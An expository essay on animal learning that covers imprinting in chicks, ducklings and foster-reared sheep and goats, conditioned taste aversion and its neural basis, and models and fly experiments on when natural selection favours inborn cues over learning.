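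The bias also seems to affect where a chick goes more than how well it learns. Bolhuis found no reports of chicks learning faster from stuffed birds than from boxes, and in some studies they needed longer with a stuffed bird to reach the same score. In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) found that chicks in training approached a stuffed fowl more than a box, but a gene associated with changes in the brain during learning was more active in the chicks trained on the box. The bias therefore looks like a predisposition without prepared learning. It doesn't block other learning, since chicks that had come to prefer the fowl could still imprint on the box.

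### Building up a picture of the mother

A hen looks quite different from behind. Patrick Bateson (2017) points out in *Imprinting and Attachment* that a chick cannot work out her back view from her front view, so it can recognize only views it has already seen. Learning these views takes time. After four sessions of 50 minutes, chicks can tell one stuffed jungle fowl from another with similar plumage.

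Chicks seem to seek out some of this experience themselves. In 1974 P. S. Jackson and Bateson exposed day-old chicks to a red or yellow flashing light for 15, 30 or 60 minutes, then gave them a pedal that changed the light's color. Chicks exposed for 15 minutes used the pedal to see the new color. This tendency was weaker in chicks exposed for 30 minutes and absent in those exposed for 60.

Bateson had proposed a model to explain this temporary preference for novelty. As a chick watches an object, it becomes more attracted both to that object and to slightly different ones, but at different rates, so for a while it prefers the slightly different ones. The chick also gets better at telling things apart, and the difference it finds most attractive shrinks. Once that difference reaches zero, the chick prefers the familiar object. A chick that first learned its mother's front would therefore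 be drawn for a time to her side and back, until it knew those views as well.

The chick also has to treat all these views as one animal, and timing may help. Don Chantrey showed chicks two objects in alternation and later trained them to tell the objects apart for food. Chicks that had seen the objects within 30 seconds of each other were slow to learn the difference, while those that had seen them more than five minutes apart learned it faster than chicks that had seen neither. Other researchers got a similar result with the side and back views of a model hen. A hen that turns around shows both views within seconds, so grouping views by time would usually be right. The effect may be delicate, though, since Bolhuis reports that another group could replicate Chantrey's results only by copying his conditions exactly.

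The bird may store something more abstract than a set of views. In *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, Martinho and Kacelnik (2016) let newly hatched mallards follow a pair of moving objects that were either the same or different in shape or color. The ducklings then chose between two pairs of objects they had never seen. For example, a duckling that had followed two spheres might choose between a pair of pyramids and a pair made up of a cube and a cuboid. Most chose the pair with the familiar relation, in this case the pyramids.

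The University of Oxford's *Bird-brained* reports that about three-quarters of the ducklings preferred the relation they had been exposed to. The Science Explorer gives the count as 77 of 113, which is 68% and closer to two-thirds. If the ducklings had chosen at random, about 56 would have shown that preference. Nobody had rewarded them for any choice. If the result is right, a simple rule like "follow what you were exposed to" can produce a preference for a relation between objects, and not just for their shapes and colors. Antone Martinho argues that this makes sense for a duckling, because its mother changes shape whenever she spreads her wings or sits half under water, and a duckling that remembered only one view of her would lose track of her.

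Hupé (2017) argues in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"* that a more robust statistical analysis calls the finding into question. The ducklings may also have responded to something simpler than sameness, since two identical objects are more symmetrical and less varied than two different ones.

*Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity* (Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik, 2019) tested directly whether ducklings learn color variety. Of 36 ducklings, twelve saw a series of multicolored cubes, twelve saw single-colored cubes, and twelve saw no cubes. In their first test, 10 of the 12 that had seen multicolored cubes preferred a new multicolored cube to a single-colored one. The preference was gone by the fifth test, probably because the tests had exposed the ducklings to both kinds. Ducklings trained on single-colored cubes behaved no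 differently from untrained ones. So there is decent evidence that ducklings can learn a general property and look for it in new objects, but weaker evidence that the property is sameness.

### Why a longer exposure matters

Fifteen minutes with a red box can give a chick a preference for it that lasts at least two days, and an hour produces about the same preference score.

An experiment that McCabe describes shows otherwise. The researchers trained chicks on the box or the cylinder for either 15 or 60 minutes, while playing a hen's maternal call to make the training more effective. The next day, half of the chicks in each group spent 30 minutes in silence with the object they had not seen. Among chicks that skipped this second exposure, the 15-minute and 60-minute groups scored about the same. The second exposure significantly reduced the preference in the 15-minute group but not in the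 60-minute group.

The extra training had made the preference more persistent, but the ordinary test could not detect this because two preferences can look equally strong until something challenges them. The experiment was small, with a few dozen chicks, and half an hour with another object is a mild challenge.

A preference also takes time to stabilize, and sleep at the right time helps. In another experiment, chicks saw the red box for two one-hour sessions. One group then rested in the dark from 5 to 11 hours after the start of training, and spent the next six hours in a wheel that turned for a minute in every half hour, which prevented sustained sleep. The other group had the disturbance first and the rest second. Both groups had the same opportunity to sleep, but the next day the group that rested first had a preference score of 84.8, while the other group scored 56.2, which is statistically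 indistinguishable from no preference. In the group that rested first, about twice as many of the recorded IMM neurons responded to the box at the end as early on. In the other group, the number had fallen back to roughly its starting level.

A follow-up found a smaller effect. The chicks' average score rose to 73.0 after training and fell to 64.1 after six hours of disturbance, so they lost only part of their preference. Other chicks received weak electrical brain stimulation, at frequencies that occur in sleep, during the first three hours of disturbance, and their average score stayed at 73.2.

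### What opens and closes the sensitive period

Chicks imprint most readily in their first three days or so. A thyroid hormone called T₃ seems to start this sensitive period. Its level in the brain peaks just before hatching, and imprinting then draws more of it into the brain.

*Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference* (Miura, Aoki and colleagues, 2018) reports that day-old chicks given a drug to block thyroid hormone production had much lower imprinting scores than controls. Four-day-old chicks are normally too old to imprint, but an injection of the thyroid hormone T₃ raised their scores well above those of untreated chicks of the same age. The injection takes about half an hour to work, according to *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone*.

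Thyroid hormone also matters before hatching. In *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching*, Serizawa, Aoki and colleagues (2023) injected eggs with a drug that briefly lowered the hormone. Levels returned to normal within an hour of hatching. The next day, these chicks approached a moving object normally in their first training session but lost interest during the second and formed weaker preferences.

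The same hormone may also control the predisposition. Day-old chicks prefer a circle that changes speed to one that moves steadily, but this preference is gone by day three. Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues (2021), in *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, abolished it on day one by blocking T₃ and restored it on day three by injecting T₃, though only in females. They argue that a chick would gain little from regaining its ability to learn without also regaining its bias toward suitable things to learn about. This is plausible, but the day-three result is hard to interpret because females injected without the hormone preferred the steady circle, perhaps because the needle had frightened them. Part of the difference may therefore come from the control group.

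Bateson argues that experience ends the sensitive period, which researchers once thought opened and closed on a schedule. Once a chick can tell the familiar object from others, it avoids the others, so it doesn't spend enough time with them to form a new attachment. This is why Lorenzi and colleagues call imprinting self-terminating. The chick can still learn, and if an experimenter confines it with a new object for long enough, it becomes attached to that one too. Consistent with this account, ducklings that saw only diffuse, patternless light stayed ready to follow things for longer.

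Randall O'Reilly and Mark Johnson got a similar result from a small neural network whose connections strengthened when the units they joined were active together. McCabe reports that the network's sensitive period ended once it had learned enough.

Experience is probably not the only thing that ends the period in which a chick can imprint. If a chick doesn't imprint, T₃ in its brain falls within a few days, and it then normally needs an injection of T₃ to imprint. But this limit isn't firm, since in one experiment that combined sights with sounds, chicks followed an object for the first time as late as ten days after hatching. It is also hard to raise a chick with nothing to imprint on, because even an isolated chick can become attached to the pattern on the walls of its pen.

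### How far imprinting can be reversed

In the 1960s Eric Salzen and Cornelius Meyer kept chicks with a colored ball for three days, then replaced it with a ball of another color for three more. The chicks first preferred the original ball and then the replacement, so the strong version of Lorenz's claim is false.

A weaker version holds up better, because the first attachment isn't completely lost. When Jeremy Cherfas and A. Scott repeated the experiment and then isolated the chicks for three days, the preference for the first ball returned. Bolhuis and Bateson found that it could also return after chicks spent three days with both objects together, at least when the objects differed in shape and pattern as well as color.

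The chick's predisposition makes an attachment to a fowl, live or stuffed, much harder to reverse than an attachment to a box or toy. Chicks that had imprinted on a red box shifted toward a stuffed fowl after a day's exposure to it, but chicks that had imprinted on the fowl did not shift toward the box. In another study, chicks that started with a toy windmill later became attached to a moving cup, while chicks that started with a live hen did not.

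A chick can switch its attachment from one hen to another. When John Kent gave chicks three days with one live hen and then three days with another, they came to prefer the second. Four hours of separation were enough for them to lose their preference for a familiar hen. The predisposition keeps boxes and cups from displacing a chick's attachment to its hen, but it doesn't keep other hens from doing so. If selection had favored staying with the mother above all else, protection against other hens would have mattered most. Bateson suggests that this flexibility benefits birds that nest in colonies, where a young gull that has lost its parents may survive by getting other adults to feed it.

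These experiments show what chicks can do when they have no choice of company, but they are weaker evidence of how often chicks switch in nature. Bateson warns that laboratory conditions can be seriously misleading here. Wild hatchlings spend most of their first day underneath their mother and seem to pay her little attention.

### From following to mating

Early companions can also affect whom an animal courts as an adult. Biologists call this *sexual imprinting*, and in birds it takes place later than filial imprinting and serves a different purpose. Bateson argues that a chick needs to recognize its own parent because other adults may attack it, and that an adult needs to know what its close kin look like so it can choose a mate who looks slightly different.

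In Bateson's experiments on mate choice, male Japanese quail preferred females that looked slightly different from the birds they had grown up with, and quail of both sexes preferred first cousins to nestmates. Domestic chickens show a similar preference for slight differences, but not if experimenters damaged a brain region called the IMM soon after the chicks hatched.

The Westermarck effect only makes childhood companions less attractive. Quail also use the birds they grew up with as a reference point, and are most attracted to mates that are similar but not identical to them. This preference could steer a quail away from both its siblings and birds that are too unlike it, provided its nestmates were kin.

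The longest test of whether such preferences last comes from mammals. Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues swapped newborn sheep and goats between mothers of the two species (*Mothers determine sexual preferences*, 1998). Goats raised 21 lambs and sheep raised 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* (1998). As adults, the males strongly preferred to socialize and mate with females of their foster mother's species. The females also preferred their foster mother's species, but less strongly. The face was an important part of the attraction for both sexes.

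The animals then spent three years in flocks containing only their own species. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that the males' preferences hardly changed. Within one or two years, the females switched to mating only with their own species, though they kept some social interest in females of the other species.

The males preferred their foster mother's species although all the animals had grown up in mixed groups. Even males raised alongside a companion of their own species had this preference, so a lack of contact with their own kind doesn't explain it. Fostering changed how the lambs played and groomed, but not their aggression, climbing, browsing or calls.

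Ewes don't usually raise goat kids, so the species of the mother that raises an animal is normally an almost perfect guide to the animal's own. Because the cue is so reliable, there may have been little selection for males to revise what they learned from it. When the cue was wrong, however, the females' less persistent preference let them end up with mates of their own species, while after three years the males still preferred females with whom they could hardly ever have had offspring.

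## How do animals learn which food made them ill?

A rat that eats something poisonous may not feel sick until an hour or more later. By then it has often eaten other foods, moved to another place, and heard and smelled many other things. To learn from the illness, the rat has to link it to the poisonous food rather than to something else. Researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*.

Poison, unlike kinship, gives an animal feedback, but the feedback is late and ambiguous. Many animals develop a *conditioned taste aversion*, a dislike of a flavor that preceded an illness, often after a single experience. The proxy cue is roughly a new flavor tasted before feeling sick, and the target is toxicity.

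The psychologist John Garcia came across this kind of learning in the 1950s while studying how low doses of radiation affect rats. As Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, the radiation seemed to do little except make the rats drink less, and only in the radiation chamber, where their water came from plastic bottles. They drank from glass in their home cages. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste. When he flavored the chamber's water with saccharin, the rats drank much less.

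### Flavor goes with illness, light and noise with pain

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats would learn to avoid any cue that came before shock or illness. Each time a thirsty rat licked a spout, it got water sweetened with saccharin and set off a light and a noise. Some rats then received electric shocks, while others became ill from X-rays or a toxin. After several rounds, the researchers tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided only the water paired with the light and noise, while the rats that had been ill avoided only the sweet water.

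The reversal shows that what the rats learned to avoid depended on the combination of cue and punishment, a pattern called prepared learning. It rules out two simpler explanations. If rats just learned more easily about tastes than about lights and noises, the shocked rats should also have avoided the sweet water. If illness were just a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats should have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Domjan points out that the result shows a readiness to connect lights and noises with pain as much as it shows something special about taste and illness, although people usually cite it for the second.

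Garcia later repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. In his 1980 lecture *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, he reports that shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, while illness made them avoid pellets with a particular taste.

However, neither experiment had a control group. Every rat experienced the cues together with a punishment, so nobody could tell how much the rats would have drunk without training, or whether they had connected the cue with the punishment. Illness alone might make a rat wary of tastes for a while, and shock alone might make it wary of lights and noises. Psychologists call such a general increase in responsiveness *sensitization*. Because the training took several rounds, wariness left over from one round could have directed the rat's attention in the next.

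Domjan and his student Van Miller confirmed this selective sensitization in 1981. Rats that had just received a shock avoided an unfamiliar light or noise, and rats that had received a lithium injection 35 minutes earlier were wary of saccharin, which they had never tasted. Both effects were brief. The avoidance of lights and noises was gone if the shock came five minutes before the test, and the wariness of saccharin was gone if the injection came six hours before.

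Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment in which sensitization could not produce the result. Each rat had one training session, in which either a flash of light or a sweet taste was followed by either shock or illness. The next day it received the other punishment with no cue, so all the trained rats had experienced both before the test on day six.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Drinking when the cue returned on day 6 |
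|---|---|---|
| Light, then illness | Shock | No sign of an aversion |
| Light, then shock | Illness | Almost none |
| Sweet taste, then illness | Shock | Almost none |
| Sweet taste, then shock | Illness | No sign of an aversion |

Two more groups received only harmless salt-water injections, to show how much untrained rats would drink.

The learning affects more than drinking. In 1984 Miller delivered the taste through a tube in the rats' mouths, so they didn't have to approach anything. Rats that had learned to connect the taste with illness gaped and wiped their chins when they tasted it, while rats that had learned to connect a noise with shock froze when they heard it. Garcia interprets the gaping as a change in liking. He thinks a flavor that precedes illness becomes unpleasant in itself, while one that precedes shock becomes a warning sign.

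An adult rat could have learned from thousands of meals that stomach trouble follows tastes and not lights. To test whether rats need this experience, Domjan and his colleagues trained rat pups one day after birth. The pups could not yet see or hear, so the researchers used the feel of a cardboard surface in place of light and noise. Illness produced an aversion to a taste but not to the cardboard, and shock did the opposite. An inborn readiness is the more plausible explanation for this bias, though experience in the womb could still explain it.

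The finding appears in introductory textbooks, but by Domjan's count fewer than a dozen papers have studied it with the full design, and five of those came from his own laboratory. About three thousand reports cover taste aversions more generally.

### Bridging the delay

In 1966 Garcia and his colleagues also gave rats sweet water and then, after various delays, injected them with a drug that causes nausea. Delays of up to half an hour made little difference to the rats' aversion to the water. According to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning*, rats still learned when the injection came 75 minutes after the drink. This was startling because animals had learned little or nothing in experiments that paired sights or sounds with food or shock if the delay was longer than a few seconds.

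The longest delay between eating and illness that still produces an aversion depends on the flavor and the illness. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin report that rats acquired an aversion to saccharin when they were spun on a turntable as much as nine hours after drinking it. But in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, Kalat and Rozin (1973) describe an experiment in which rats poisoned six hours after drinking sugar water acquired no significant aversion to it.

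The psychologist Samuel Revusky suggested that rats can learn over such delays because they associate illness mainly with flavors, which leaves few cues to compete. A rat may taste nothing for hours after a meal, so that meal is still the most recent candidate when it falls ill. If rats could associate illness with anything, they would connect it with whatever they had seen or heard most recently.

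This is probably part of the explanation, but two findings suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. Longer delays weaken the aversion even when the rat tastes nothing in between. Domjan's one-day-old pups also had the bias toward flavor, but they didn't learn an aversion when the injection came 30 minutes after the taste, although they did when it came right after.

Kalat and Rozin proposed that rats learn during the delay between tasting a new flavor and becoming ill. A rat first treats the flavor as possibly dangerous, then gradually reclassifies it as safe as time passes without illness. The rival view was that the rat's memory of the flavor fades. To compare these explanations, Kalat and Rozin gave some rats a new drink half an hour before poisoning them, some four hours before, and some at both times.

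If memories fade, the second drink should have refreshed the memory, and rats that drank twice should have learned at least as strong an aversion as rats that drank only half an hour before being poisoned. If rats learn that flavors are safe, those that drank twice should have learned a weaker aversion, because they had already had four hours to find the drink harmless. Kalat and Rozin ran the experiment four times, with somewhat shorter delays in the last, and each time the rats that drank twice learned the weaker aversion. In the first run, those rats later drank a median of 7.5 ml, similar to the 5.75 ml for rats that drank only four hours before being poisoned. Comparison rats, poisoned a full day after the drink, drank 17 ml.

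Fading memory alone cannot explain this result, but it could if the first drink also makes the flavor less novel right away, so that the second has less effect. Kalat and Rozin leave open whether the rat learns that a flavor is safe or only that it predicts nothing.

### Why new flavors get the blame

Rats that had drunk a solution once without harm developed a weaker aversion to it after a later poisoning than rats tasting it for the first time. Kalat and Rozin found that a single drink three weeks before the poisoning weakened the aversion about as much as one the day before. They also found no significant difference between one earlier drink and three, or between one and seven, though the groups were small.

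A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why one safe meal can matter so much. Suppose one new food in ten is poisonous, and a poisonous food causes illness nine times out of ten. Ignoring illness from other causes, a rat that eats a new food and stays well can reduce its estimate of the danger from 10% to about 1%:

$$P(\text{poisonous} \mid \text{no illness}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 1} \approx 0.011$$

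If the rat then becomes ill after eating this food with a new one, and only one of them is poisonous, the new food is ten times as likely to be the cause. A second safe meal would reduce the 1% chance that the familiar food is poisonous to about 0.1%, but the first safe meal accounts for most of the total reduction.

Novelty makes the learning easier, but it isn't essential. Garcia lists aversions to familiar drinks in rats and to familiar prey in coyotes and hawks. Chronically ill animals often reverse the usual preference and seek out new foods. This also makes sense as credit assignment, since an animal that feels ill day after day has some reason to suspect its regular diet.

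### How illness reaches back to an earlier flavor

Nausea begins after the flavor has left the rat's mouth, so the brain must somehow link the two. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, investigated where and how it does this. They gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and injected them with lithium chloride 30 minutes later. The drink was new to some of the mice, while others had drunk it on each of the four previous days. Two days after the injection, the first group strongly avoided the drink, and the second group still preferred it to water.

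The researchers then examined whole brains for a protein that marks recently active neurons. A network of regions in the amygdala, known for its role in learning about threats, responded more to the new flavor than to the familiar one when the mice drank it, when they felt ill, and when they tasted it again days later. The familiar flavor mostly activated other regions, especially the lateral septum. Artificially activating the lateral septum while mice drank something new prevented them from learning the aversion, which suggests that the brain's response to familiar flavors can block the learning.

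The researchers implanted fine probes in the central amygdala to follow individual neurons. The new flavor activated 34% of the recorded neurons, compared with 11% for water and, in a separate experiment, 17% for a familiar flavor.

They considered three ways in which the flavor and the illness could meet:

- The flavor neurons might stay active until the illness arrives.
- The illness might switch the same neurons on again.
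- The illness might activate other neurons, which later become part of the memory.

The recordings favored reactivation. After each mouse drank, the researchers moved it to a different box, so that its surroundings would not remind it of the drink, and waited 30 minutes. Nearly all the neurons became less active during the wait. The researchers then used light to stimulate *CGRP neurons*, hindbrain cells that carry signals of malaise and are named after a signaling molecule they produce. Each burst of stimulation reactivated the neurons that had responded to the new flavor but had little effect on those that had responded to water. Lithium chloride had a similar effect, but not in mice whose CGRP neurons the researchers had destroyed.

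Flavor neurons that responded most to the malaise signal also responded more strongly to the flavor in the later test. When no illness followed the drink, the amygdala's response to it weakened over the next few days and came to resemble its response to water. This change may be roughly what learned safety looks like in the brain, but it doesn't confirm Kalat and Rozin's proposal that the change begins within the first few hours.

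Reactivation is therefore a plausible solution to the credit-assignment problem, since the brain would not need to keep the neurons that represent the flavor active for hours. But the experiment does not prove that reactivation causes the learning. Destroying the CGRP neurons removes both the reactivation and much of the malaise signal, and either loss could impair learning. The recordings also compared one new flavor with water, so they don't show how a mouse that had eaten two new foods would learn which one made it ill.

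Something must also mark the flavor neurons during the wait. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the enzyme protein kinase A does this. New flavors raised its activity in the central amygdala, while familiar flavors had little effect. But the rise lasted only tens of seconds, so the mark would have to be a longer-lasting change that the enzyme sets off. The researchers did not measure such a change.

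CGRP neurons do more than signal malaise, because a largely separate group of them responds during the meal. Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues recorded individual CGRP neurons while mice drank a liquid food and then became ill from lithium chloride (*Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, October 2025). Drinking activated 23% of the cells and illness activated 43%, but only 4% responded to both.

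The CGRP neurons seem to matter for learning. Jarvie and colleagues silenced them while mice drank a new sweet solution, but not during the illness that followed. The mice drank as much as untreated mice on the first day, so they apparently still liked the taste, but they did not develop the usual aversion to it.

Zimmerman and colleagues stimulated CGRP neurons with light, which probably activated both groups. Some of the reactivation they saw could therefore have come from cells that normally respond to drinking. This is less of a problem for their lithium chloride experiment, because the illness itself produced the signal.

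### Different feeders, different cues

The rule "blame the flavor" is less strict than the first experiments suggested. Galef and Dalrymple, in *Toxicosis-based aversions to visual cues in rats*, found that rats can develop illness-based aversions to the look of food, and that these are stronger than aversions to the look of the food bin or the feeding chamber. A light or a noise may therefore be a weaker cue partly because it is not a property of the food.

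A taste can also make another cue easier to learn. Garcia reports that rats learn an aversion to an odor alone only if illness follows almost immediately, and a delay of 30 minutes prevents this learning. If the odor comes with a strong taste, they later avoid the odor by itself, even when the illness came two hours after the drink. This result surprised psychologists because a strong cue usually makes an animal learn less about a weak one presented with it. The learned aversion is useful because the rat can then reject the food by smell, without tasting it again.

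A distinctive taste can also help birds learn to avoid food by its color. Hawks that ate a black mouse and then received a toxic injection later rejected both black and white mice. If the black mouse had also tasted unusual, the hawks backed away from the next black mouse on sight but readily ate white ones. Pigeons learned little about blue water alone, but after drinking water that was both blue and salty, they avoided blue water without salt.

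Some birds can learn what made them ill from its color alone. Bobwhite quail learn in one trial to avoid water darkened with vegetable dye, even if they become ill half an hour after drinking it, and color is a stronger cue for them than taste. Gaston (1980) found that chicks given colored sugar water before an illness relied on its color, and did not learn to avoid it when only its taste was new.

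A natural explanation is that birds generally choose food by sight, while rats rely more on smell and taste. Pigeons don't fully fit this explanation, since they also find food by sight but learned little from color alone. Still, an inborn bias that suited one way of feeding would often lead an animal that feeds another way to link its illness to the wrong thing.

Vampire bats may have lost the ability to learn which food made them ill. *An exception to the rule* (Ratcliffe, Fenton and Galef, 2003) compared the common vampire bat, which lives entirely on blood, with one insect-eating and two fruit-eating bats. The researchers flavored the other bats' food with cinnamon and the vampires' blood with citric acid, then gave every bat an injection that made it vomit, either immediately or an hour later (method described in Milius, *Vampire bats don't learn from bad lunch*). The insect and fruit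 eaters barely touched cinnamon-flavored food when they were next offered it, but the vampires showed no significant aversion to the flavored blood.

Ratcliffe and colleagues take this as evidence that taste aversion is a specialized adaptation. Blood from a living animal is rarely poisonous, so a vampire bat would gain little from the ability. It might even harm the bat, which would have nothing else to eat if it learned to dislike blood.

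A poor sense of taste may also explain why vampire bats fail to learn. *From the ultrasonic to the infrared*, a review of the senses of bats, suggests this because the genes behind sweet and savory taste appear not to work in vampire bats. But citric acid is sour, and earlier tests had shown that vampires reliably detect it. They may still have found it less striking than the other bats found cinnamon, and using different flavors weakens the comparison. A single blood-feeding species also can't establish what caused the loss. Researchers can study that question more directly by evolving prepared learning in the laboratory.

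### When the wrong food gets the blame

In nearly every experiment described above, the animals learned to avoid a flavor that had not made them ill. The researchers caused the illness, not the saccharin or Kool-Aid. The rats on the turntable avoided a harmless drink because they had motion sickness after drinking it. The mechanism responds to nausea that follows a flavor, whether or not the flavor caused it.

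Even nutritious food can trigger this learning. Jarvie and colleagues paired a flavored sweetener with an infusion of either concentrated fat or salt water into mice's stomachs. The mice given salt water later took 86% of their drink from the sweetened bottle, while those given fat took only 51%. Such a large dose of fat apparently made the mice uncomfortable.

Chemotherapy creates the same problem in people, because the drugs often cause nausea and patients still have to eat. Garcia cites a 1978 study by Ilene Bernstein in which children developed aversions to familiar foods. Ordinarily, a child who becomes nauseous a few hours after a meal may well have eaten something bad. When a drug causes the nausea, the same sequence provides almost no information about the food. The child still learns from it in the same way, and so avoids food during an illness in which eating well matters.

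Such mistakes may have done little harm for most of evolutionary history. An animal with many foods to choose from loses little by avoiding one unnecessarily, while eating the same poison twice could kill it. A mechanism that often makes animals avoid harmless food can therefore still benefit them overall. These mistakes do more harm to a patient who has lost weight or an animal with few alternatives.

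### How long an aversion lasts

Garcia reports that rats first tested a month after their illness showed no apparent loss of the aversion. According to the encyclopedia article *Aversion to Food*, most college students surveyed report at least one food aversion, usually a strong and long-standing one.

Molero-Chamizo and Rivera-Urbina (2020), in *Taste Processing*, explain that these aversions can fade if the animal tastes the flavor again and stays well. In the laboratory, researchers can get a thirsty rat to taste the flavor again by offering it nothing else to drink. A wild rat with other food available may never do so, and a mistaken aversion may therefore persist. Chicks similarly protect their first attachment by avoiding unfamiliar objects. In both cases, the preference persists partly because it keeps the animal from experiences that could change it, and it might not last if the animal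 were forced to confront the alternative.

Unlike imprinting, taste aversion does not depend on an early sensitive period. Zimmerman and colleagues used adult mice, and most of the classic experiments used adult rats. Adults are better at it than newborns, since day-old pups can connect a taste with illness but not across a half-hour delay. Domjan and his colleagues found that the ability to learn across a delay develops on about the same schedule as other forms of working memory. A chick usually needs to identify one mother, and soon, but a rat may meet new foods throughout its life and would be at a disadvantage if it stopped learning about them as an adult.

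The philosopher John Locke described a lasting aversion to honey more than three centuries ago, in a passage that Garcia quotes. A grown man who has eaten too much honey feels sick when he hears it mentioned, and he knows why. Locke observed that if the man had overeaten honey as a child, he would have the same reaction but wrongly believe he was born with the dislike.

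## When does natural selection build a cue in?

A rat has to learn which flavors are dangerous, but it seems to be born ready to connect illness with flavor. A chick has to learn what its mother looks like, but it will approach things with a head and neck without training. In both animals, selection has fixed one part of the response, and the animal learns another part from experience. Biologists have used simple mathematical models to work out when selection favors innate responses and when it favors learning, and a few have tested the models by evolving fruit flies in the laboratory.

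### Fixed response or learning

The behavioral ecologist David Stephens argued that environmental change can either favor learning or make it useless, so the common explanation that learning evolves because the world changes is too simple. If the best action differs from one generation to the next, an inborn response will often be wrong. But if conditions change so quickly that an animal's past experience is a poor guide to its next decision, learning won't help either.

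Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, therefore treat these as separate quantities. The fixity of the best action, $f$, is the fraction of generations in which the same action is best. The reliability of experience, $r$, is the probability that an animal's experience points to the right action. In a stripped-down version, an animal has two possible actions and only the right one does it any good. An animal born to take the usual best action is right with probability $f$, and an animal that follows its experience is right with probability $r$. Learning therefore pays when

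$$r > f$$

If one action is best in 70% of generations and experience indicates the right action 90% of the time, learners are right 90% of the time and animals with the fixed response only 70%. If experience were right only 60% of the time, animals with the fixed response would be right more often than learners, even though the environment changes just as often.

Combining both sources wouldn't do any better here. Suppose an animal's experience points to the action that is usually wrong. The odds start at 7 to 3 in favor of the usual action. Experience that is 90% reliable multiplies them by 1/9, giving 7 to 27, so the animal should follow its experience. Experience that is 60% reliable multiplies them by only 2/3, giving 14 to 9, so it should stick with the usual action. In both cases, it does what one of the simpler animals would have done.

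Learning also has to outperform a built-in cue by enough to make up for its drawbacks. *Experimental evolution, behavior and genetics* (Versace, 2015) cites experiments in which flies bred for better learning had less competitive larvae and shorter lives.

However, the simple comparison understates the risk of a fixed response, because growth multiplies across generations. When an inborn response is wrong, it is wrong for the whole lineage in the same generation, while learners who make independent mistakes fail a few at a time. Suppose a wrong choice halves an animal's offspring. Relative to a lineage that is always right, learners who are right 90% of the time grow by a factor of 0.95 per generation. A lineage whose fixed response is wrong in 30% of generations averages $0.5^{0.3} \approx 0.81$, which is worse than the 0.85 that ordinary averaging would suggest. Learners lose this advantage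 if a misleading season causes them all to make the same mistake.

The comparison applies to each part of a behavior separately, so an animal can inherit one part and learn another. A mole-rat has to learn who its littermates are, because they are different individuals in every generation. But without feedback about kinship, its experience is no better than chance ($r = 0.5$) at showing which cues indicate kin, so any inborn rule that has usually been right is more reliable.

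*Sinking In* (Heyes, Chater and Dwyer, 2020) describes a computer simulation in which learners evolved for 500 generations, and their success depended on how quickly they learned the grammar of their language. Some genes biased them toward a particular grammatical feature, while neutral genes let them learn either alternative, but more slowly. When the language stayed the same, the correct biases took over. When the language changed at least as fast as the genes, the neutral genes prevailed, because a bias toward an earlier form of the language was a handicap.

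Dunlap and Stephens tested their model on flies, using a method that other researchers had devised. A female fly first meets two egg-laying surfaces that smell different, one of which contains quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. Later she chooses between the same two surfaces without the quinine. The experimenters breed only from eggs laid on the surface they chose as correct, so they can control both how often experience is right and how often the same surface is best. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), Dunlap's doctoral thesis, reports that after 30 generations these two frequencies together determined whether flies evolved to learn or not to learn.

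The dividing line is probably less sharp than the formula implies. In another selection experiment, flies evolved better learning even though the same choice was the right one in every generation. Perhaps they started without a strong inborn preference for that choice, and learning was the quickest way to come to make it.

### Which cue to learn from

An animal that learns still has many cues to learn from, and the same reasoning suggests that it should favor those that were most reliable for its ancestors. Suppose color always indicates the safer of two places to lay eggs, while odor indicates the wrong one half the time. A fly that relies on color always chooses the safer place, while a fly that gives both cues equal weight, and picks at random when they conflict, chooses it only 75% of the time.

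In 2014, Dunlap and Stephens published a test of this idea in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), a bat researcher's blog post, summarizes the design. The flies evolved for 40 generations in four artificial worlds, with ten populations in each. In one world, color always indicated which of two surfaces had quinine, while odor was right only half the time, no better than chance. In another, odor was the reliable cue. In the third, both cues were reliable, and in the fourth, neither was.

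The experimenters made odor unreliable by changing which eggs they kept. In an example from Heyes and colleagues, flies had encountered quinine on a blue surface that smelled of banana. The experimenters kept only the eggs that these flies later laid on surfaces that weren't blue, whatever the smell.

As predicted, the flies evolved to learn better about odor and worse about color where only odor was reliable, and the reverse happened where only color was reliable. Heyes and colleagues describe the flies as learning about the reliable cue but not the other, while Dunlap-Lehtilä reports only that they learned better about the reliable one.

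This is the most direct evidence that a history of reliable cues can produce a bias in learning, but the bias may not be prepared learning. Dwyer objected in 2015 that the flies might just have become more sensitive to one kind of stimulus. A fly that notices odors more will learn more about them whatever they predict. The experiment can't rule this out, because quinine was the only outcome. Garcia and Koelling used both illness and shock, so they could show that the cue the rats learned from depended on the punishment.

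Heyes and colleagues propose a fly experiment in which color predicts quinine and flavor predicts a change in temperature. If flies evolved to learn more about color only when the outcome was quinine, and more about flavor only when it was a temperature change, a general increase in attention could not explain the result. Nobody can run this test on the original evolved populations because they died out during the pandemic shutdown, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's laboratory. Heyes and colleagues also think attention and behavior explain the rat findings better than a special link between taste and illness does.

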